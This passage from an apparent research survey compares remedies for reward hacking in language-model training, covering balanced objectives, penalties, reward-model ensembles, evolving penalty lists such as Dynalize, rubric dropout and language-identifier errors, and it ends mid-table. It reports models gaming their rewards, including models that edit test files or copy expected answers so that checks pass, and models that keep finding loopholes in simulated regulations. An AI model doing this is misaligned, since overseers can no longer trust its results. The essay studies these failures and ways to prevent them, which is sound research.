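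Readability scores from the runs with and without the penalty are not on the same scale, because the penalised averages include a 10 for every flagged answer. The untrained model averages −2.44 without the penalty and 1.39 with it, although its translations are the same. GRPO's averages of −2.98 without the penalty and −0.66 with it therefore can't be compared. Within the penalised runs, MO-GRPO averaged −0.47, slightly worse than GRPO, even though it had fewer flagged answers. Its Chinese must have been a little harder to read, but the judge still preferred it by a small margin.

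### Why balancing also reduced the existing fault

MO-GRPO cut non-Chinese output from 14.7 to 5.6 per cent without a detector. In the Japanese experiment, however, the readability of Llama3-8B-Instruct's output stayed suspiciously high under MO-GRPO.

Under plain GRPO, the share of non-Chinese answers rose by 54 percentage points, while average TRank improved by 0.54 and average BLEURT fell by 0.07. If the change of language explains all of this, switching language raised an answer's TRank by about 1.0 on average and lowered its BLEURT by about 0.13, so the plain sum of the two rewarded the switch.

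Standardising the scores changes the comparison. On social media posts, the largest part of the test set, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 1.05 for TRank and 0.096 for BLEURT. In these units, a switch gained about 0.96 in readability and lost about 1.35 in accuracy, so MO-GRPO would discourage it. For the English answer in the Japanese experiment, a similar calculation with the spreads for news text gives a gain of about 2.9 and a loss of about 1.9, so balancing could limit that drift but gave no incentive to reverse it. These spreads are again across different sentences, so the figures are only a rough guide.

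### Why the remedies work well together

A large penalty in the readability score compresses differences in the total reward under GRPO. MO-GRPO limits this compression to differences in readability, so accuracy still separates good translations from bad ones.

The next table shows this for an invented group of three translations in Chinese and one in English. The sign of readability is reversed, as in training, so the penalised English answer gets −10.

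| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, most accurate | 0.75 | 2.0 | +0.49 | +1.73 |
| Chinese, intermediate | 0.70 | 2.5 | +0.58 | +1.07 |
| Chinese, easiest to read | 0.65 | 3.0 | +0.66 | +0.41 |
| English, penalised | 0.57 | −10 | −1.73 | −3.20 |

GRPO gives the three Chinese translations nearly the same advantage and slightly favours the least accurate, whereas MO-GRPO clearly favours the most accurate. Readability has almost no influence on the choice among the Chinese translations in this group, because the penalty has compressed the differences in their readability scores. It regains its full influence in groups without a penalised response.

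The penalty also reverses the effect of readability, so both objectives count against English and the result no longer depends on which of them differs more.

But standardising also limits how strong the penalty can be. In a group of eight, the size used in these experiments, a single penalised response can't score lower than −2.65 on any one objective, however large the penalty. If that response scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on each of two other objectives, its total is +0.35 and training reinforces it. Ichihara and colleagues used only two objectives, so this could not easily happen. A developer with more objectives might have to give extra weight to the penalty objective.

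### How far the result goes

The translation experiment covers only one model of about 3 billion parameters, one language pair and one size of penalty. Ichihara and colleagues repeated a simulated decision problem with five random seeds, but they report no repeat runs or confidence intervals for translation. With 997 test sentences, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, before counting any variation between training runs. The lead of 2.3 to 2.5 points for the combined remedies could be chance, unlike the 38-point gain from either remedy alone.

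The judge was a small language model, and langdetect was used both to apply the penalty and to count failures. Ichihara and colleagues did not try the penalty on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the problem was less severe without it. GRPO won 53.9 per cent of comparisons with that model and MO-GRPO won 68.1 per cent. The Japanese experiment gives some support to the results without a penalty, as Llama's win rates there were 35.6 per cent with GRPO, 42.6 per cent with Dr. GRPO and 68.8 per cent with MO-GRPO.

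### Balancing needs a scorer that registers the failure

Balancing worked in these experiments because BLEURT compares each translation with a reference translation in the target language. It therefore scored wrong-language answers a little lower, and standardising gave that small difference enough weight to affect training.

If no objective registers the failure, changing the weights can't help. Let u be an answer in the wrong language and v one in the right language. If u scores at least as high as v on every objective, then

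w₁R₁(u) + … + wₙRₙ(u) ≥ w₁R₁(v) + … + wₙRₙ(v)

for any weights that are not negative. MO-GRPO doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same mean from both scores and divides them by the same standard deviation. Trust-Anchored Gating has the same limit, since its reward never falls when an answer does better on any of its objectives.

WALAR's two scorers, quality estimation and word alignment, can both reward a translation into the wrong language. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues describe both as language-agnostic. In one example, where a sentence about USA Gymnastics was to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave a Korean translation −2.36, close to its perfect score of 0. The learned metric xCOMET gave the Korean version 97.9 and a Chinese version with added content only 81.1. Word alignment compares only meaning, so a faithful Korean translation can score as well as a faithful Chinese one.

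Liu, Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on both scores without the language check, so no experiment shows how often it would have used the wrong language. But neither score rewards using the right language over the wrong one. The language check supplied this missing information, as the reference translation did in the experiments by Ichihara and colleagues.

### Ensembles that share an error

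Adding more scorers might cover such gaps. Researchers have studied this mainly through ensembles, in which several reward models score the same quality and a rule such as the mean combines their scores. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this works. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue.

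Averaging five reward models reduced the damage from individual errors. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, those picked by a single model beat the starting model's summaries in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 90 per cent for an ensemble with five separate pretraining runs.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the reward models in the ensemble shared. In a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

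More cautious ways of combining the scores did not solve this. One rule subtracts the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, which lowers the reward when the scores differ. But the members all gave these answers similarly high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the model's answers far from the data the reward models were trained on, where the reward models all make the same error.

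Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60 per cent of the variance and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5 per cent, about the same as averaging two independent judges.

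They also prove that nobody can find a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so a developer needs outside information or an extra assumption about the errors to find the rest. In translation, a reference text or a language identifier can provide that information.

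Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a matching result for the trained policy. They assume that the ensemble's reward models are drawn independently from one distribution and that the policy is optimal for the training objective with a KL penalty of weight λ. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the distribution's average reward. If that average is biased, adding reward models only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

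Even a small bias shared by the whole ensemble can matter. In the setting Monteiro Paes and colleagues study, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. With λ = 0.05, an answer that the whole ensemble overrates by 0.1 becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a correctly rated answer of equal quality that started with the same probability. They did not test ensembles experimentally.

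Using evaluators from different model families may not prevent over-optimisation either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. The evaluators were Qwen3-4B-Base, which was also the model being trained, and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

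Balancing usually combines scorers that measure different qualities, such as accuracy and readability. These scorers are therefore less likely to share an error than five copies of one reward model, but WALAR shows that they still can.

### Removing, penalising or constraining a hacked component

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared four remedies that a developer can apply after finding which part of a reward a model exploits. It tested them on models that had already learned to exploit their rewards.

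The researchers first estimated the reward from the model's behaviour. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four answers from the version before reinforcement learning, and used the network's score as the estimate. They then divided the score into contributions from different features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a signal into many features of which only a few are active at once. Features that contributed unusually strongly to the scores of known examples of hacking formed a hacked component, H, and the remaining features formed a clean component, C.

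The four repairs continued training from the hacked model:

- Removal rewarded C alone.
- Penalising rewarded C − ηH, where η sets the strength of the penalty.
- Constraining rewarded C while an adjustable multiplier kept the average of H below a limit, typically 10 to 20 per cent of its original level.
- Distillation sampled 16 answers per prompt, chose the one with the highest C − ηH, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers that had little of H.

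The table includes ordinary training with PPO (an older reinforcement-learning algorithm) and a KL penalty, the best-known general safeguard. "Reward gap" is the proxy reward minus the true reward in a simulated task. "Win rate" compares answers of matched length, so longer answers have no advantage.

| Method | True reward | Reward gap | Win rate | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
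|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Removal | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalising | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constraining | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Finding the hacked component mattered more than the choice of repair. Removing the component closed 67 per cent of the reward gap, penalising it closed 78 per cent and constraining it closed 76 per cent, whereas the KL penalty closed only 24 per cent. A length penalty, which targets a single known fault, left a gap of 1.32.

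Penalising probably did better than removal because the model already had the habit. Removal stops rewarding the habit but doesn't discourage it, and the repair's KL term also kept the model close to its hacked starting point. A penalty discourages the habit directly. The penalty didn't make the model less careful here, since refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

Constraining performed almost as well as penalising and did not require the developer to choose η, though it still required a limit on H. Beigi and colleagues rank distillation last of the four, which fits most of the results, but distillation had the highest win rate in the table. They estimate that it gives about 80 per cent of the benefit with half the computation.

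Beigi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results and did not test balancing. Like a penalty, their method can only correct hacking that someone has already recognised, because it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of it.

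## Whether the model moves on to a failure nobody listed

A penalty covers only the failure that its detector recognises. The main objection to penalties is that a model kept from one exploit will find another, as the WALAR models did when they stopped answering in the wrong language and started padding their answers and copying words. If this usually happens, there will always be a failure that the existing penalties don't cover.

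### The nearest unblocked strategy

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, its best plan becomes giving people heroin. When the programmers subtract 100 points for that, its best plan becomes giving people cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it switches to inventing a new drug, again changing the plan just enough to avoid the penalty.

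The problem recurs under three conditions. The AI searches for whatever scores well, so the feature that made the blocked plan score well also favours similar plans. The domain contains too many of these plans for anyone to list. And the designers can't write down exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose.

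Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people were unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing minus a few ad hoc penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". WALAR is a small system of roughly this kind, and it worked fairly well. But a translation model has far fewer options than the AI in the example, and its failures during training do little harm.

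In language-model training, the objection depends on four premises:

- Another exploit exists, meaning a bad answer that the reward overrates and no penalty covers.
- The exploit pays. It has to earn more than the honest answers the model can write, though it may earn less than the blocked exploit did.
- The model can reach it. As Clay and colleagues found, training may never teach a behaviour that the model hardly ever produces.
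- Nobody notices the exploit in time to penalise it too.

Even if all four premises hold, blocking the first exploit can still help. Suppose honest answers get a reward of 0.7, exploit A gets 1.0 and exploit B gets 0.9. In the idealised training described earlier, with a KL penalty of weight λ, each answer's probability grows in proportion to exp(reward/λ). With λ = 0.05, the three kinds of answer have the following shares.

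| Type of answer | Before training | After training | After training with A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 17.6% | 64.2% |
| Exploit A | 1% | 72.6% | 0% |
| Exploit B | 1% | 9.8% | 35.8% |

Blocking A makes B more than three times as common, but honest answers increase by the same factor. B was already overrated before the block, and A was displacing it. If B's reward were 0.95, B would make up 60 per cent of answers after the block, so how much the penalty helps depends heavily on how much reward the next exploit gets.

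### Qualities that the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved theorems about a related problem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward covers only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

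A second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that the person ends up worse off than any level chosen in advance. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, and can't fall below zero. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with every attribute at 5. Further optimisation lowers it to 14.1, with 7.07 for each rewarded attribute and zero for the other two.

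Adding diversity to the reward raises the final total to 17.3. Well-being still falls to zero, but the designer is better off than at the start. So a longer list can help even if it is incomplete, at least where the possible damage is limited.

The theorems hold for every weighted sum with positive weights, so they count against balancing at least as much as against penalties. A penalty can add an attribute that was missing from the reward.

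The theorems assume that attributes compete for resources and that optimisation runs to the end. But developers can stop training early, and some qualities hardly compete. For example, a translation can be in the right language without being less accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that regular updates can prevent the decline. At each update, the person rewards the attributes whose small gains are currently worth most for the resources they use. If the optimiser wastes nothing and the world changes slowly enough between updates, the person's situation keeps improving until the attributes competing for a place in the reward are equally worth raising. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward at first, but not after all four attributes reach 5. If the optimiser might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system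 off immediately.

### Dynalize

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested regular updates on language models. Their method, Dynalize, keeps an ordinary reward model and adds penalties during training:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the answer triggers.

Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 answers from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores, the current penalties and a label showing which answers training would reinforce. It looks for flaws in the reinforced answers and describes them as new penalties. Each round can add at most one penalty, and only if the flaw appears for at least two prompts. A separate check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties.

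A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then judges every answer against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it. Training continues while GLM 5.2 runs, so the updates don't delay it. Like Dr. GRPO, the training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight of 0.5 isn't rescaled.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the model wrote the counsellor's next reply, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, the model wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on human preferences between stories scored them. They measured quality separately with MindEval, which rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

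| Task and reward | Best quality | Average quality, steps 150–200 | Final quality | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In the run that used the reward model alone, quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Stopping that run early would have avoided the fall, but Dynalize's final quality was higher than that run's peak. Dynalize also lost a little quality after its own peak, so it slowed over-optimisation but didn't end it.

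About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural phrasing and freedom from templates. Many of the penalties target unnatural or templated phrasing. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the gain wasn't only stylistic. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the conversations, but two other language models rated the same conversations and found gaps at least as large.

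### The twenty counselling penalties

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. The numbers in the table are the training steps at which GLM 5.2 proposed them.

| Area | Penalised behaviour |
|---|---|
| Questions | Elaborate hypotheticals (15), several questions at once (37), menus of options (97), hedged wording (112) |
| Unrequested explanation | Scientific background (25), reasons for suggesting a tool (57), short lectures (102), how a technique works (162), background before a proposal (177) |
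| Repetition | Restating the patient's words at length (30), elaborate paraphrase (117) |
| Steering | Crediting the patient with insights they had not expressed (5), turning to the future unprompted (72) |
| Style | Casual filler (47), comments on the conversation itself (62), disclaimers (87), too many dashes (152) |
| Reassurance and instructions | Promising that an exercise is no burden (167), stressing that it need not go perfectly (182), over-detailed instructions (187) |

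The five penalties for unrequested explanation look much like Yudkowsky's succession of drugs. The list already covered scientific explanations at step 25, but GLM 5.2 was still proposing close variants at step 177. Either the model kept finding explanations that earlier descriptions didn't cover, or the check for overlap missed near-duplicates. In the second case, a reply could receive several penalties for one long explanation.

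Replies that open with "Okay" show how specific a penalty's effect can be. With the reward model alone, their share grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such opening is harmless, but a counsellor who starts most replies that way sounds mechanical. Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered the habit. This was apparently the penalty for casual filler at step 47, which gives "Okay, so" as an example. GLM 5.2 had proposed five other penalties by then, and none had stopped the habit from spreading.

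The penalties didn't create most of these faults. Baldo and colleagues checked replies from the run without penalties against the same 20 descriptions. More than 90 per cent of the replies had at least one fault, and the average was over four per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The reward model was already encouraging many of the faults. But this count covers only listed faults, so it can't show whether unlisted ones became more common under Dynalize. The higher MindEval scores suggest that any such increase did less harm than the penalties prevented.

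A fault can also return after its penalty is removed. The creative-writing task led to 15 penalties, including one for excessive length that GLM 5.2 proposed at step 25 and had to reintroduce at step 45. Without penalties, the stories converged on a single theme, and by the end almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

### Correcting the reward model instead

A developer could use the discovered faults to train a better reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply had scored well and triggered no penalty, while the other had triggered one. The reward model's accuracy on the test set hardly changed, going from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent.

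When Dynalize trained a model on the corrected reward alone, quality again rose and then fell. They found 15 faults under the new reward model and describe them as mostly different from the earlier ones. But at least five of the published descriptions closely match earlier penalties, including those for asking several questions at once and for restating the patient's words.

One new fault was extremely short replies, such as "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the original penalties targeted padding, so the extra training pairs may have made the reward model score short replies too highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly updating a reward model reduces over-optimisation only with some update methods.

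These results support the objection to a fixed list. GLM 5.2 was still finding faults at step 187 of 200, and a developer who had stopped at the first five would have missed the "Okay" habit. The results also partly answer the objection, because quality stayed higher when the list kept changing. However, Baldo and colleagues did not compare a model that keeps only the early penalties with one that receives the updates, so the effect of the updates cannot be separated from that of the early penalties.

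Dynalize can act only after a fault has appeared in the model's answers, and it easily misses rare faults. If a fault occurs independently in 1 per cent of answers, a round has only about a 4 per cent chance of sampling it in answers to two different prompts. At 10 per cent, the chance is 84 per cent. Detecting a fault at that stage is early enough to stop a verbal habit from spreading to most answers, but too late for a failure that must never happen, such as encouraging a patient to self-harm. A developer who can foresee such a failure should penalise it from the start.

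The list also tends to grow, because common faults become rarer but don't disappear, and their penalties stay active. The judge then has more to check in every answer, which raises the cost of training. Because GLM 5.2 determines what counts as a fault, it could penalise something that patients or readers value.

### Whether one exploit affects the others

The objection depends on exploits being substitutes, so that blocking one leads to more of another. They could also be linked through a general tendency to exploit the reward, in which case penalising one would make the others rarer.

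Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide the clearest evidence of models repeatedly replacing one exploit with another. They simulated 32 real regulations, as they stood before lawmakers or courts closed known loopholes, and 40 invented ones. In one simulation, a traveller earns points by reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket rules. A model wrote strategies, and a simulator scored the outcomes. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, a new rule closed it, and later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing.

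Over ten rounds, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. When training continued for 100 rounds on five regulations, it kept finding new loopholes until the end, although the best scores mostly came early. Many later strategies kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed just enough to comply with the wording of the new rule. Multiplying the penalties already in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the number of loopholes found.

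In this experiment, though, there were certain to be more exploits, because Liu, Mou and colleagues chose or built the regulations for their loopholes. The reward also included a bonus for any strategy that beat the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep searching. The result shows what happens when many exploits are within reach, but not how often that is true of ordinary training tasks.

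*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied almost the opposite case. Each model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that tested the answer. It could therefore pass by changing the target or by making the test accept anything. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The exploit was available to all eight and would have earned reward for any of them, so the difference was whether the model could find it.

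Most of the other models began to cheat if they had first been trained on example solutions of which only 1.2 per cent cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96 per cent of its answers. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of its solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3 to 38 per cent, usually by copying expected answers into the code. The model had learned a different exploit in training, so something more general had carried over.

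Penalising the cheating had the opposite effect. Larger penalties during training reduced the rate from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on a set of LeetCode problems, even though the penalty did not cover this exploit. But 15 per cent is still five times the rate before any of this training, and the penalty may have worked mainly by stopping the model's habit of cheating from getting stronger.

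The model also could not have moved to an unlisted exploit within the training task, because the detector caught every case in which the tests passed without a correct answer, just as the designer in noughts and crosses can check every square. Deciding whether a translation is in the right language is fairly similar, but deciding whether a counsellor's reply is good is much closer to the example of the regulations.

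Models also differ in how far they generalise from the exploits they were trained on to new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a test environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

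Both models had learned how to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much more likely to use them unprompted. Stopping the first exploit early could therefore prevent others in a model like GPT-OSS, but there is less reason to expect this in a model like Qwen. These models learned from examples, however, and EleutherAI had not yet tested whether penalising some exploits reduces the rest.

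### Whether more objectives leave less room

A developer who favours balancing might try to cover the unknown failures by rewarding many qualities at once. Rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt, come close to this. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met, as with the medical checklists in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

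In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics with about 26 criteria per prompt. In the medical run with their more accurate judge, a panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when judging without it.

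On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The model had learned to include more of the content the rubrics required, but its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2 per cent of the weight, while only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the model's success rate rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent on the first group but slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent on the second. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to missing penalties, though they stress that the evidence is correlational. In line with the theorems on omitted attributes, the 26 objectives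 failed to protect conciseness because hardly any of them measured it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the existing criteria harder to exploit. At each training step they ignored a random 30 to 50 per cent of a prompt's criteria, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't raise the score every time. They scored all answers in a group on the same criteria to keep the scores comparable.

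The method adds noise to answers that depend on a single criterion. If the share dropped is f, each criterion k has weight wₖ, and dₖ is an answer's result on it minus the group average, then before GRPO's standardisation the advantage has

mean (1 − f) Σ wₖdₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²dₖ².

One answer might be ahead by 1 on a single criterion of weight 4, and another ahead by 1 on each of four criteria of weight 1. With f = 0.5, both have a mean advantage of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The higher variance in the first case may slow the model's learning of narrow tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

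They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72 per cent. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

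| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The best scores during training were close with and without dropout, so the benefit came mainly from a slower decline afterwards. With 50 per cent dropout, the largest model still lost 16.4 points on science after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

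Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each with 50 per cent probability removes that requirement only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results at every model size.

They compared dropout with POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. POW3R scored 27.0 on the medical task, below the 28.2 of the run without any remedy. MO-GRPO evens out the influence of objectives, whereas POW3R concentrates it, so this result isn't evidence against MO-GRPO and, if anything, favours spreading influence widely. But neither dropout nor balancing can add a criterion that nobody wrote, just as an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make.

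### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether penalising one exploit pushes a model towards others, researchers need to know every exploit in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this possible by planting known biases in a language-model judge, and they study how easily a model discovers and exploits each one.

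With two planted exploits, A and B, the central comparison would need three training runs. In the first, the judge rewards both exploits and nothing is penalised. In the second, the judge still rewards both, but a penalty blocks A from the start. In the third, the judge has no bias towards A, which shows how common B becomes on its own. If B is equally common in the second and third runs, the penalty merely uncovers an exploit that A had been crowding out. If B is rarer in the second run than in the third, suppressing A has also suppressed B. If B is more common in the second run, the penalty itself pushes the model towards B.

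A further run could add the penalty only after the model has learned A, to see whether that experience makes B easier to learn. The researchers could also repeat the comparison with more exploits, varying how much reward each one earns and how often the untrained model produces it. They could add runs with balanced objectives and with a regularly updated list. The most important measure is the true quality of the answers, since a developer may gladly exchange a serious fault for a mild one.

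The djinn problems would suit such a test because each has a secure checker that measures real success. EleutherAI aims to answer a similar question, whether removing the easy exploits stops a model from learning the difficult ones. Its first attempts at reinforcement learning used Qwen 3 models, which learned to exploit the tests too slowly to settle the question, and it has since switched to GPT-OSS.

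## Whether the detector can be trusted

A penalty depends on what the detector flags, and detectors make mistakes. If a language check misses an answer in the wrong language, that answer keeps its full reward. If the check flags a correct translation, training makes that translation less likely.

### How language identifiers work

Ichihara and colleagues based their penalty on langdetect, a Python version of an older Java library. According to Scaladex, an index of software libraries, the Java version builds a profile of each language from Wikipedia text and then applies a naive Bayes filter. A profile records how often each short sequence of characters occurs in the language. For a new text containing the sequences g₁ to gₙ, the filter computes

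P(language | text) ∝ P(language) × P(g₁ | language) × … × P(gₙ | language),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and picks the language with the highest result. The method is "naive" because it treats the sequences as independent of one another. The library's description gives a precision above 99 per cent for 53 languages.

fastText, a text classifier, learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each sequence instead of counting how often it occurs. It averages the vectors in a sentence, and a linear classifier turns the average into a probability for each language. GlotLID, the identifier in WALAR's reward, is a fastText model. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, built it from a corpus of 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages, and consider it reliable enough to use for 1,665 of them.

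### Where identifiers go wrong

Short texts give a language detector few character sequences to use as evidence. According to its PyPI page, langdetect can give different answers from one run to the next if the text is very short or ambiguous. Vatanen, Väyrynen and Virpioja, who studied samples of 5 to 21 characters in 281 languages, say that very short strings are still difficult for methods that work well on long texts.

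Foreign names can also mislead an identifier. In a GitHub bug report, johnbumgarner (2022) gave a Chinese news headline that langdetect labelled as Korean. Another user added that langdetect had labelled a Chinese sentence containing "Python", "Requests", "Telegram Bot" and "MP3" as Catalan, with a probability of 0.71. These two cases don't establish an error rate, but translations of news and social media often contain such names.

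Text that mixes languages is difficult because the language identifier normally gives a whole sentence one label. fastText averages over the words in a sentence, so a few foreign words hardly change the result. This may be why WALAR needed a second detector for copied source words.

Closely related languages cause the largest errors. Kargaran and colleagues tested GlotLID on FLORES-200, which has 1,012 test sentences in each language. GlotLID labelled 693 of the Awadhi sentences as Hindi, 905 of the Dari sentences as Iranian Persian, and 1,008 of the Cantonese sentences as Mandarin. A penalty based on these labels would apply to at least 68 per cent of correct translations into Awadhi, 89 per cent into Dari and nearly all into Cantonese. Some of these errors may come from problems in FLORES-200, which other researchers have reported. A developer could accept the label "Hindi" when the prompt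 asks for Awadhi, but the check would then also accept answers written in Hindi.

For languages with little written data, an identifier can fail completely. GlotLID recognised Tetum, a language of Timor, in text from its own sources. But when Kargaran and colleagues tested it on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), it labelled no sentences as Tetum. If the same happened during training, WALAR's floor would give every Tetum translation −25, and the model would learn nothing from them.

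The next table compares GlotLID with two older identifiers, fastText's 176-language model and Google's CLD3, on the languages GlotLID shares with each. F1 combines precision (the share of sentences given a label that are in that language) with recall (the share of the language's sentences that get the label). The false-positive rate is the share of sentences in other languages that get the label. All figures are averages over languages.

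| Identifier | F1, FLORES | False positives, FLORES | F1, UDHR | False positives, UDHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
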